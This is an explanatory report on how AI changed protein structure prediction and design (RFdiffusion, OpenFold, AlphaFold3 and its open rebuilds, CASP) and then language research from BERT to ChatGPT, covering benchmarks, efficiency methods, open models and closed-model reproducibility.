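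### From prediction to design

Protein designers work in the opposite direction from structure prediction, starting with a shape, or a job for the protein to do, and looking for a sequence that will fold accordingly. David Baker's lab had worked on this long before DeepMind took up biology. In 2003 it made Top7, a small protein with a fold nobody had seen in nature. The lab's program, Rosetta, scored candidates with formulas for the forces between atoms, and most designs failed in laboratory tests.

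In 2021 the lab tried a prediction network instead. A program started with a random sequence, changed one amino acid at a time, and kept the changes that made the network's predicted distances more definite. The lab made 129 of the resulting proteins in bacteria, and 27 of them were stable and behaved consistently with their predicted structures.

RFdiffusion, which Joseph Watson, David Juergens and colleagues published in 2023, worked much better. It applies the method behind AI image generators to RoseTTAFold, the lab's answer to AlphaFold2. To prepare training examples, a program takes a known protein, treats each amino acid as a loose piece, and scrambles the pieces over 200 steps:

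noisy position = √a × true position + √(1 − a) × random position

The number a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 along the way. When it reaches 0.25, the true position has a weight of 0.5 and the random one 0.87. The program also turns the pieces at random. The team fine-tuned RoseTTAFold to recover the original protein from the scrambled one. Designing a protein that binds to a target then goes as follows:

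1. The user supplies the target's structure and marks where the new protein should attach.
2. The program scatters loose pieces at random near the target.
3. The network predicts a finished protein, and the program moves the pieces a small part of the way towards it. It repeats this until the pieces form a clean backbone.
4. A second network, ProteinMPNN, chooses a sequence that should fold into that backbone.
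5. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape of that sequence, and the designers discard it if the prediction doesn't match the design.
6. The lab makes the surviving proteins and measures whether they bind.

The team made 95 designs for each of five targets, including a protein on the surface of the flu virus, and 19% of them bound. That was about a hundred times the success rate of the older Rosetta method on the same targets, so a lab could expect one binder from about five designs instead of about 500. Fairly weak binding counted as success, so many of these proteins would need more work before they could become drugs. In a separate test of symmetrical assemblies, at least 87 of 608 designs had the intended number of copies.

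AlphaFold2 contributed to RFdiffusion's success. Baker's lab had found earlier that using AlphaFold2 to discard bad designs raised the success rate nearly tenfold. The lab also had a head start in design from RoseTTAFold, the network it had built while competing unsuccessfully to make the best structure predictor. A version of RFdiffusion trained from scratch for the same length of time, without starting from RoseTTAFold, did much worse.

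Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the other half for structure prediction. Baker's award is a poor guide to what an ordinary group could achieve by switching problems, because he already had twenty years of experience in design and a large laboratory for testing his designs.

Companies also moved into design, and Baker's institute now works with one of them. In October 2026 the institute released RFD4-Proteina, an open model developed with Nvidia. UW Medicine's press release *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) reports five to ten times the success rate of earlier models in computer tests, at five to ten times the speed. It gives no overall success rate for the laboratory tests. Four doctoral students led the project, and a computing grant from the foundation of Nvidia's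 chief executive was critical.

### Retraining AlphaFold2

DeepMind did not release AlphaFold2's training code, so outsiders could test the finished network but could not find out how training it on different data would have changed it. Gustaf Ahdritz, Mohammed AlQuraishi and colleagues wrote the missing code and released it in 2022 as OpenFold, along with the training data. Their retrained network was about as accurate as DeepMind's and could handle longer proteins on one GPU.

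They then trained the network on reduced datasets. When trained on 10,000 protein chains, under 8% of the full set, it was almost as accurate early in training as when trained on the full set, and fell behind only later. In another experiment, they removed nearly all the examples of one of the two common local structures, coiled helices or flat sheets. The network still predicted that structure fairly well, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a catalogue of known shapes.

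Saved copies of the network from different stages of training showed how it learned. Its predicted proteins first stretched out along a line, then spread into a plane, and finally filled three dimensions. Helices appeared in the predictions before sheets did.

Fully training the network still took more computing power than most labs had, but it learned so much early in training that a small group could compare designs in short runs. Other researchers study the trained network itself. *Match and Correct* (2026) describes a computation that recurs in its layers.

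### AlphaFold3 and the protest

In May 2024 DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug discovery, published AlphaFold3. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs, a task called co-folding. AlphaFold2 moved whole amino acids into place, which works only for proteins. AlphaFold3 starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness in steps, so it can build any kind of molecule.

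*Nature* published the AlphaFold3 paper in May 2024 without the code. Academics could use a website instead, but it limited the number of predictions per day and the choice of small molecules, and its terms banned commercial use. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting that nobody could check or build on the results. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so that November, but only for non-commercial use, and academics had to apply for the model weights.

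By then several groups were rebuilding AlphaFold3. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 the same month, under a licence that let companies use it. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) attributes Boltz-1's development to the dispute over AlphaFold3. Boltz-2, built with the drug company Recursion, followed in June 2025 and also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released Protenix.

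AlQuraishi's group and its partners took longer over OpenFold3 because they wanted others to be able to train it. The *OF3p2 technical report* describes the second preview version as the only rebuild of AlphaFold3 that outsiders can train from scratch and that comes close to the original's accuracy. Companies support the project through a consortium so that they don't each have to build the same basic model, according to SynBioBeta's *OpenFold Consortium Unveils Preview OpenFold3*.

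AlphaFold3's licence still hinders research. *BioEmu2* (2026) tests a new model against existing ones but leaves out AlphaFold3 for licensing reasons.

### How accurate the rebuilds are

The rebuilds are now close to AlphaFold3 and to one another in performance. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* still rates AlphaFold3 above both versions of Boltz at predicting structures. *Blitz* (2026) compares a version of Boltz-1 with Protenix on seven measures. Protenix scored slightly higher on all seven, but the margins of error overlapped on five.

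The choice of protein matters far more than the choice of model. OpenBind, a British project to collect data on how drugs bind to proteins, tested several models on structures that it had only just measured. In each case a model made 25 predictions, and the test counted a success if any of them was right. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, gives these results:

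- On an enzyme from a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease, OpenBind's own model succeeded 92% of the time. Its top-ranked prediction was right 74% of the time.
- On FatA, a plant enzyme, Protenix succeeded 39% of the time, OpenBind's model 28% and OpenFold3 14.5%.
- On the enzymes that copy the genetic material of the dengue and Zika viruses, success rates were below 10%. The models often put the small molecule in the wrong part of the protein.

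OpenBind built one of the models in this test but reported that a competitor did better on FatA, which makes the figures more believable. The dengue and Zika enzymes are flexible and unlike most of the training data.

University tests found similar weaknesses. Morehead and Cheng (2024) report that AlphaFold3 has trouble when a small molecule binds in an unfamiliar way. Jianlin Cheng's group at the University of Missouri, which had come third in the 2018 prediction contest, was now also building tests. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* tested co-folding models on 557 new structures of one coronavirus protein. The models placed known binders better than older docking programs, which try many ways of fitting a molecule into a fixed protein. But they were poor at rejecting molecules that do not bind, which a drug company needs to do when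 it screens millions of candidates.

Some useful work on these models takes very little computing. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026), by members of the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, reports that a prediction is more likely to be accurate when several models agree on it. The group used predictions that others had already published, from AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix, OpenFold3 and three versions of Boltz.

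Better measurements may help more than another rebuild. AlphaFold2 learned from decades of public data on protein structures. AlQuraishi, who is involved in OpenBind, says in Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* that no equivalent data exists for proteins bound to drugs. OpenBind measures these structures at Diamond, Britain's national X-ray facility, and trains its models on the public supercomputer Isambard-AI. In 2020 AlQuraishi had advised academics to consider problems where the data is scattered and secret. OpenBind goes further by producing new data and releasing it for free.

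### Complexes, RNA and moving proteins

DeepMind stopped entering CASP, the field's blind prediction contest, after 2020, but many university teams built their entries around DeepMind's software. Accuracy in predicting complexes of several protein chains rose sharply in 2022. The organisers describe the 2024 results as a possible plateau (CASP, 2026).

Predictions for single protein chains had little room left to improve. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that at least one team had correctly predicted each fold in the 2024 contest. The remaining errors involved irregular regions, fragments of longer chains, and proteins that change shape when they bind to others.

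Predictions of protein complexes improved only moderately. The main exception was for complexes containing antibodies. An antibody attaches to a virus or other target through loops that vary from one antibody to the next, so there is little shared evolutionary history to learn from. Dima Kozakov and Sandor Vajda, whose groups had developed docking software for many years, correctly predicted more than 60% of the antibody complexes, far more than anyone else. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, their main method was neither AlphaFold3 nor the version of AlphaFold2 for complexes.

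The structures of antibody complexes remain difficult to predict. *Guiding Where the Antibody Binds* (2026) collected 21 recent complexes for which Protenix-v2 failed to produce even a moderately good structure from 1,000 random starting points per complex.

The 2024 results also showed that teams often generated a good model of a complex but failed to pick it out. In the second stage of the 2026 contest, the organisers gave all entrants a large set of ready-made AlphaFold predictions a few days after releasing each complex. A group with few GPUs could therefore work on choosing the best prediction.

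By CASP's count during the 2026 contest, 103 groups had submitted structures for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, compared with 99 for single protein chains. In 2024, deep learning had usually done no better on RNA than older methods, and both had failed badly when no similar structure was known. Deep learning has far fewer known structures to learn from for RNA than for proteins.

One response is to replace alignments of related sequences with other information. RNAbpFlow, from Virginia Tech, relies on which parts of the RNA pair up. Zhang (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, reports that it got 12 of 14 RNA molecules right in a blind benchmark, compared with 8 for AlphaFold3. The sample is small, and methods that use alignments still have an advantage on larger RNAs.

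Many proteins also switch between several shapes as they work, and a single predicted structure misses this. In 2020 AlQuraishi expected academics to be safe from industry on protein motion for at least five years. Four years later, Microsoft released BioEmu, which generates many plausible shapes of one protein. Frank Noé, who led the work, had come from the Free University of Berlin. Microsoft partly made up for the shortage of experimental data by training on a huge quantity of physics simulations. CASP now tests predictions of several shapes, partly by comparing them with blurry measurements that no single structure would fit.

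The 2026 results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single chains, complexes and immune complexes. Wei Zheng, who led the Nankai side, had worked with Yang Zhang at Michigan, whose group was runner-up to DeepMind in 2018. The team's system gathers extra evolutionary data, runs several existing predictors in parallel and picks the best result. It ran on one of China's largest supercomputers, so most universities could not copy it directly. The report is based on the supercomputing centre's own announcement and gives rankings without accuracy scores, so it doesn't show whether the plateau has ended.

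### Where the experimenters went

Most protein scientists do experiments, and AlphaFold2 changed which ones were worth doing. Measuring one structure can cost $100,000 to $300,000. Two studies from 2026 examined which proteins experimenters chose after the release, and their findings seem to conflict.

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that a long decline in work on novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2. The share of novel targets had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It then stayed roughly level, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) found that AlphaFold2 had directed experiments towards proteins closer to existing knowledge.

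| | Sun and colleagues | Mohnen and Gans |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 245,396 structures of any protein | 530,495 proteins that a curated database listed before 2017 |
| What counts as new | No structure more than a year old for any protein at least 70% identical | The first structure of that particular protein |
| Comparison | The field's own trend before 2021 | Proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well and proteins that it predicts badly |
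| Result | The share of new targets stopped falling | Repeat structures rose by 64%; first structures did not rise |

Mohnen and Gans also estimate that deposits of structures rose by 41% for a protein that AlphaFold2 predicts confidently from end to end, relative to one for which it has no confident prediction. Deposits are rare either way, averaging 0.019 per protein per year, or about one every fifty years.

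The two findings can largely be reconciled because a protein can be both "novel" and "close to existing knowledge". Suppose a lab determines the structure of a protein that is 60% identical to one with a known structure. Sun and colleagues count it as novel because 60% is below their threshold. Mohnen and Gans count it as a first structure near known ones, and proteins that are more than 30% identical almost always share a fold. If AlphaFold2 encouraged many labs to choose proteins like this, both studies would be right.

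The two studies also compare different things. Mohnen and Gans cancel out any change that affected all proteins equally, so they would miss a general rise in interest in new targets. Sun and colleagues would detect such a rise but cannot be sure that AlphaFold2 caused it because, as they acknowledge, laboratories were reopening after the pandemic at about the same time. Two of their findings do suggest that AlphaFold2 played a part. The decline stopped mainly among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well, and papers citing AlphaFold2 studied 38% more novel proteins than other papers did.

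The two studies still conflict over the share of novel targets among well-predicted proteins. Mohnen and Gans find many more repeat structures in this group but no more first structures, which should make the share fall. Sun and colleagues find that it stopped falling. Differences in samples and ways of counting might explain the conflict. For example, Sun and colleagues count everything a team deposits on one day as a single project, while Mohnen and Gans leave out large batches. Applying both measures to the same structures would show whether these differences are the cause.

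Deposits showing new shapes of a known protein, or a protein bound to another molecule, rose sharply, while structures from unexplored protein families and entirely new folds became less common. Mohnen and Gans offer a plausible explanation for this shift. A good prediction makes it less valuable to measure the same shape, but it makes other experiments cheaper. For example, a lab that wants to see how a drug attaches to a protein can start from the predicted shape.

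This could become a problem for later AI models, which will be trained on data from today's experiments. A lab that measures an isolated protein pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to whoever trains the next model. Public funders have paid for such work before. From 2000 to 2017, a US programme chose proteins from families with no known structure, though fewer than 3% of its targets led to a deposited structure.

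### Closed models and a disbanded team

The most accurate systems are becoming closed again. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs described IsoDDE, a successor to AlphaFold3, in a report that gave results but little detail about the method. By the company's figures, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold3 on a difficult set of proteins bound to small molecules. Isomorphic released neither code nor weights, so academics cannot check this or work out what caused the improvement. Genesis Molecular AI's *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* (2026) makes a similar claim for another closed model, though outsiders can at least run the same test because OpenBind's data is public.

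An open equivalent of IsoDDE may already exist. BioAtlas' *open drug design engines* lists OpenDDE, which a group at Aureka AI released in July 2026. Its developers say it matches IsoDDE, but outsiders have not yet tested that claim broadly. If the claim holds up, the open version followed IsoDDE by about five months.

Some of the university researchers who rebuilt AlphaFold3 have since left for industry. In January 2026 the main developers of Boltz started a company of the same name with $28 million from investors. They said they would keep releasing open models, but the company also has to earn money.

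In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Some members had joined Isomorphic or other Google projects, many of them more than a year earlier, and Jumper had announced a move to Anthropic. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, Debora Marks of Harvard, whose group developed some of the ideas behind AlphaFold, asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, expected little harm because other people were now doing the work.

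Protein scientists could be relaxed largely because AlphaFold2's code, weights and predictions were already public. Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction within Google, which earned little from it directly. The database and prediction server remain available.

CASP, the contest that made AlphaFold famous, nearly closed in 2025, when its grant from the US National Institutes of Health ran out with no renewal in place. DeepMind then offered a one-time gift to keep it going for about 12 months, according to a STAT report that [VENETO] boboviz (2025) relayed on a forum run by Baker's lab. The assessors are independent, so the gift gave DeepMind no obvious influence over the results. But for a time, a public contest that any university could enter depended on a gift from a company that no longer took part. The 2026 contest went ahead, and its website again names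 the National Institutes of Health as a sponsor.

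## Language research from BERT to today's chatbots, 2018 to 2026

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that gets computers to work with human language. Until 2018, most NLP tasks, such as translation, question answering and summarising, had their own specialists, datasets and systems. Three models then changed which of this work was worth doing: BERT in 2018, GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about those years, and several described work that they or their students had given up.

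### BERT, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

All three models are transformers. Few academics foresaw in 2017 how important that design would become. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, remembers a research team deciding that transformers were a passing fad.

To train BERT, Google hid about 15% of the tokens in ordinary text and had the network guess them from the words on both sides. The larger version had 340 million parameters and took four days to train on 64 TPU chips. Google then let anyone download it. A student could add a small output layer and fine-tune the whole model for a new task in a few hours on one GPU, and the result usually beat systems that specialists had spent years designing. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, recalls researchers abandoning many projects. Anna Rogers, then a postdoctoral researcher, recalls a research group deciding it had to work on BERT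 because everyone else was.

GPT-3 was harder to build on because it had 175 billion parameters and researchers could use it only through OpenAI's API. It often needed no fine-tuning, because a user could describe a task in a few lines of text, perhaps with examples. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on recent students' dissertation topics, and what had taken a student five years now seemed to him like a month's work. Christopher Potts of Stanford tried to show with logic questions that GPT-3 was a party trick, but had to admit to colleagues that it was much more.

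ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a week before one of the field's main conferences. According to Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day, and attendees asked each other what was left. McCoy says that academics often lose a project to a competitor, but ChatGPT eliminated whole types of research. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, says that no intellectual work was left on many topics because applying the language model solved the problem.

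Some doctoral students formed support groups, and those already writing dissertations had to change direction quickly. Dugan knew nobody who quit, though some students became cynical and put off their work. Company researchers had to change too. Nazneen Rajani, then at the AI company Hugging Face, learned days after the conference that the company had fired some of its research team. Those who remained had to choose between pretraining models and turning pretrained models into chatbots.

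These are memories, mostly from people with successful careers, so they probably understate how many left the field. But they suggest that access to the models mattered as well as what the models could do. BERT made many methods obsolete but gave every lab a better starting point. GPT-3 and ChatGPT made many research tasks obsolete, and most improvements academics might have made to the models were possible only inside OpenAI.

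### Opinions before ChatGPT

Researchers were already worried about companies' influence before ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the field from May and June 2022. Of the respondents who took a side, 74% agreed that private firms had too much influence, with agreement at 82% among academics and 58% among people in industry. Overall, 82% expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years.

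The survey also asked people to guess how others would answer. Respondents expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. Half thought explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 88% thought the field focused too much on benchmark scores. A young researcher might therefore have pursued scale or benchmark scores partly because they misjudged what colleagues valued.

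The results cover 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. Americans made up 58% of the respondents, and many respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter, so it reflects the public argument in the United States better than it reflects the whole field.

In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) place this period in a longer history. They interviewed 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, and many described the same cycle. After an important new method appears, researchers rush to apply it to every task they can think of. This work is easy to publish and often well cited, but people don't respect it much, and the risk that someone else will publish first increases as the field grows. Once the obvious applications run out, researchers study the method's flaws, make it more efficient or try to understand it, until someone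 finds another method and the rush starts again.

BERT fits the pattern well, as nearly half of the papers in the ACL's archive cited it in 2021. It was new, however, for almost everyone to use the same few models and software, which cut the time a new student needed to get started from six months to a few weeks. Reviewers also began to expect more from papers. One interviewee said that they used not to demand that a paper match Google's translation system, which everyone knew was better, but had since started to do so.

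### Finding out what BERT had learned

Studying BERT took little computing because Google had already paid for the training. In 2019 McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen, at Johns Hopkins and Brown universities, tested a standard task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. A fine-tuned BERT got 84% right on the usual benchmark. The researchers suspected that it often relied on shared words, so they wrote templates that produced 30,000 sentence pairs. Consider these two sentences:

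- The judge was thanked by the lawyer.
- The judge thanked the lawyer.

In some sentence pairs, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the first does not imply the second. BERT usually gave the wrong answer on such pairs, doing far worse than guessing. The benchmark did not reveal the problem because it contained few of them. Adding some to the training data helped considerably.

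The same year, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning at Stanford looked for grammar inside the model. Linguists draw a sentence as a tree, with links between words that depend on each other. BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, h, and Hewitt and Manning looked for one matrix B that would turn these lists into distances in the tree:

number of links between words i and j ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

They trained only B, on sentences that linguists had already analysed, and left BERT unchanged. On new sentences, the distances recovered about 82% of the links, compared with about 60% for a network with random weights. So BERT had learned a good deal of syntax without anyone building it in. This partly vindicated the linguists, since their trees described something real in the model, but it gave engineers little reason to add a parser. Later research on the internals of open models has gone far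 beyond recovering grammar.

### Benchmarks and SWE-bench

As models improved, the field needed harder tests. GLUE, a set of nine language tasks mostly from New York University and the University of Washington, came out in April 2018. Models passed its estimate of human performance in just over a year, and passed the estimate for its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about 20 months. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees compared this pace with part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), which researchers had worked on for about 20 years.

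Sam Bowman, who helped run both benchmarks at New York University, had to check submitted results. More and more of them came from applying old or simple ideas at a larger scale. Bowman became interested in where this would lead and now works at Anthropic. Michael found the scaling contest dull and later moved into AI alignment.

A benchmark can still give a small group a lot of influence. In 2023 Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, released SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software. They built it in three steps:

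1. Collect about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects.
2. Keep those that fixed a reported problem and also added or changed tests.
3. Run the tests before and after the change, and keep a case only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

This left 2,294 tasks. A model receives the old code and the problem report and has to edit the code. It succeeds if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. The best model in the original experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved about 2%.

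Companies adopted SWE-bench quickly, probably because it tests models on fixing bugs, which customers pay for. An industry interviewee had complained to Gururaja and colleagues that most academic benchmarks were not real tasks. A computer can score the answers without human judges, using tests that the projects' own developers had already written, so the Princeton group didn't have to write them.

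The group lost some control over the benchmark as it became a standard. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 developers to check the tasks and released a cleaner set of 500, SWE-bench Verified, which became the version companies usually reported. Claude Opus 4.5 solved more than 80% of it in November 2025. Early in 2026 OpenAI stopped using it because many of the unsolved tasks had faulty tests and models had seen some of the solutions in training. SWE-bench was useful for a little over two years, about average for a good benchmark in this period, but it helped turn the largest companies towards the kind of work it tested.

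### FlashAttention and QLoRA

Other academics made the models more efficient. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published in 2022, speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others. Comparing N tokens produces N² scores. For a batch of 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each, a model with 16 attention heads (units that make these comparisons in parallel) produces about a billion scores per layer, which take up 2 gigabytes.

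A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one next to its processors. On an A100, the smaller memory holds only about 20 megabytes but is more than ten times as fast. Ordinary programs wrote the whole table of attention scores to main memory and read it back several times, so the processors spent much of their time waiting for data.

FlashAttention never writes out the table. It works through the tokens in blocks small enough for the fast memory. Attention produces a weighted average, so the program needs to keep only the average so far, A₁, and its total weight, W₁. When the next block arrives, with average A₂ and weight W₂, it combines them:

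new average = (W₁ × A₁ + W₂ × A₂) / (W₁ + W₂)

If the first block has an average of 10 and a weight of 3, and the second has an average of 2 and a weight of 1, the combined average is 8, the same as the full table would give. During training, the program later recalculates the scores it needs instead of storing them.

| Attention in a medium-sized GPT-2 model, on one A100 | Standard | FlashAttention |
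|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The new method is nearly six times as fast, even though it does more arithmetic. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build models, added it in 2023, and a 2024 version had co-authors at Meta and Nvidia. Dao's group needed to understand GPUs deeply but needed only a few of them. Companies benefited from the method as much as universities did, so it did not narrow the gap between them.

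QLoRA helped small labs more. Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington published it in 2023 as a way to fine-tune very large models on one GPU. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 12 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for the direction to adjust it, and 8 for running averages that steady the training. A model with 65 billion parameters therefore needs 780 gigabytes, or about ten of the larger A100 GPUs, not counting memory for the data passing through it.

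QLoRA saves memory partly by storing each original parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the 65-billion-parameter model to about 33 gigabytes. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the researchers spaced them to suit the bell-shaped distribution that the parameters usually follow, and gave each block of 64 parameters its own scale.

Second, it leaves those parameters fixed and trains small additions to them, an idea called LoRA that came from Microsoft:

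output = Wx + BAx

W is a large fixed matrix, x is the input, and A and B are thin matrices. If W measures 8,192 by 8,192, it has 67 million parameters. With a width of 64, A and B have about 1 million between them. Only A and B need the extra memory for training. When a calculation uses W, the program expands it back to 16 bits, one piece at a time.

The team fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA in 24 hours on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, a tiny fraction of the median academic project's computing. The resulting chatbot, Guanaco, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a small set of questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. That figure overstated Guanaco's quality, and the researchers themselves warned that such chatbot benchmarks were unreliable. The method did save memory, and Hugging Face built it into its widely used software. The team also needed LLaMA's weights,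 and could not have done the same with GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released that model's weights.

### Neglected languages and questions about language itself

Large companies initially served a few languages much better than the rest. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta Magazine that the first idea in India after ChatGPT came out was to run an English model and translate its answers. But a translated maths problem about dividing a key lime pie makes little sense to people who have never heard of one. Bali became more interested in models that could handle such cultural differences.

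Some of this work depends more on people who speak the language than on GPUs. Masakhane, a network of African researchers that Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria co-founded, organised people to mark the names in news articles in ten African languages. Kelechi Ogueji, Yuxin Zhu and Jimmy Lin at the University of Waterloo then used the articles to test AfriBERTa, a model they had trained from scratch in 2021 on less than 1 gigabyte of text in 11 African languages. Facebook's XLM-R had been trained on about 2,500 gigabytes in 100 languages, but AfriBERTa did better than XLM-R in several of the African languages and was competitive overall. A small lab could compete because there was so little text in these languages for a bigger computer to train on.

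Linguists also gained a new way to test old arguments. Noam Chomsky and others had claimed that language models can learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones, and so reveal nothing about human language. Julie Kallini, a doctoral student at Stanford, tested this in 2024 with Potts and three others. They altered English to mark singular verbs with a separate S. In one version the S came straight after the verb, as in "She paint S the old garden fence". In another it came four words later, as in "She paint the old garden fence S". No known human language places markers by counting words.

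The team trained small models from scratch on 100 million words of each version. The models learned the counting version less well than the one with the marker next to the verb, and had the most trouble with versions that shuffled the words. By the rule in the first section, training a model of this size on ten passes through that much text would take a couple of A100-hours, so a student can run many such experiments. The result is evidence against the strong claim that all languages are equally easy for a model. It does not show that models learn as people do, and a 2025 study of 12 languages found a less clear divide between real and impossible languages than the English experiments suggested.

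### Building an open model

Beltagy instead concluded from ChatGPT that language researchers now needed huge, expensive models of their own, much as physicists need the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Ai2 had more resources than most universities and started building such models. It released its first OLMo models in February 2024, with their weights, training text, code, logs and hundreds of saved intermediate versions.

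Most open-weight models are released without their training text. With OLMo, a researcher who gets a surprisingly good answer can search the text to check whether the model had seen the answer in training. Researchers can also use the intermediate versions to see when an ability appeared. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had already released the fully open Pythia models, but the 7-billion-parameter OLMo was trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, eight times as many as Pythia.

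By the same rule as before, that run would take about 230,000 hours on A100s, or the same computing time as 19 median academic projects. Ai2 used a public supercomputer in Finland as well as rented GPUs. So a well-funded non-profit could copy industry openly, and one such effort could supply many labs. It would make little sense for each university to repeat it.

### The dispute over closed models

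Most academics had to decide whether to study the companies' models as they were. After GPT-3, Rogers considered building another benchmark but no longer saw the point. Rogers told Quanta Magazine that finding out whether GPT-3 could do something was "product testing for free" and did not answer a research question. Others called such work "API science". In a 2023 post that Willison quotes in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Rogers proposed that reviewers should not require comparisons with models that aren't open and reasonably reproducible.

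Rogers later became an editor-in-chief of ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language conferences. Its guidance is now that reviewers should not ask for closed models as baselines. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that they knew of no other conference policy on studying closed models.

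They also set out what goes wrong. A company may change the model without saying so. The product may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, so an outsider can't tell whether a good answer came from the language model. And many experiments need the probabilities the model gives to different words, which a chatbot does not show. How much this matters depends on the question:

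| Aim of the research | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if the version is fixed and the other parts of the product are known | Enough |
| Explain how a model works inside | Not enough | Sometimes enough; may need training data or code |

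In one test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, accuracy changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023 for models with the same names. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor at Princeton soon pointed out that the original test contained only primes. GPT-4 had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime", and was poor at the task both times. Its behaviour had changed, but the test made the change look like a loss of ability. Researchers could have checked this much more easily if they had had an unchanging copy of each version.

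The same secrecy makes it hard to explain impressive results. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) lists "emergent properties" among the common claims about language models that need re-examination. Outsiders who cannot see the training data cannot reliably tell whether an ability emerged unexpectedly or the company trained the model on that task.

The main argument for studying closed models is that they are the ones people use, and often the most capable. Michael recalls colleagues saying that they needed to work at the frontier and that closed models were what was available. An industry researcher told Gururaja and colleagues that physics has only one Large Hadron Collider, and that computer science was having its own CERN moment. But CERN is a public body that outside scientists help to run, while OpenAI can change or remove its model at any time. Most of the researchers Gururaja and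 colleagues interviewed doubted that experiments on such models were sound science.

Banning closed models would also hurt some poorer labs, because using a model through an API requires no local GPUs. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* that use of open-weight models rose with a country's income, while use of closed models was only weakly related to income.

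Rogers is right that a commercial product's test score is rarely a lasting scientific result. But a product that hundreds of millions of people use is worth testing for its own sake, as a drug or a car is, especially if the test might reveal harm. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, showed in late 2023 that the latest GPT models were suddenly bad at multiplying three- or four-digit numbers, a failure the companies had little reason to publicise themselves. Some people took offence. Choi still thought such work important, but did not want to do only that and has moved towards other problems.

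### When a company withdraws a model

Researchers learned how fragile this work was in March 2023, when OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model that many papers had used. OpenAI suggested GPT-3.5 instead, but AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* pointed out that the two were not comparable. OpenAI then agreed to keep Codex available to researchers for a while.

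Dong and colleagues measured the problem across 74,029 papers in the ACL's archive. They used a language model to list the models in each paper, checked a sample by hand, and compared the list with the companies' retirement dates. Since 2023, nearly half of all papers have used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 95% of the papers with such models used one of OpenAI's. By June 2026:

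- 71.6% of these papers used at least one version that its developer had retired or marked for retirement;
- 34.3% used at least one that had already shut down;
- for 1,348 papers, every closed model from the three companies had shut down.

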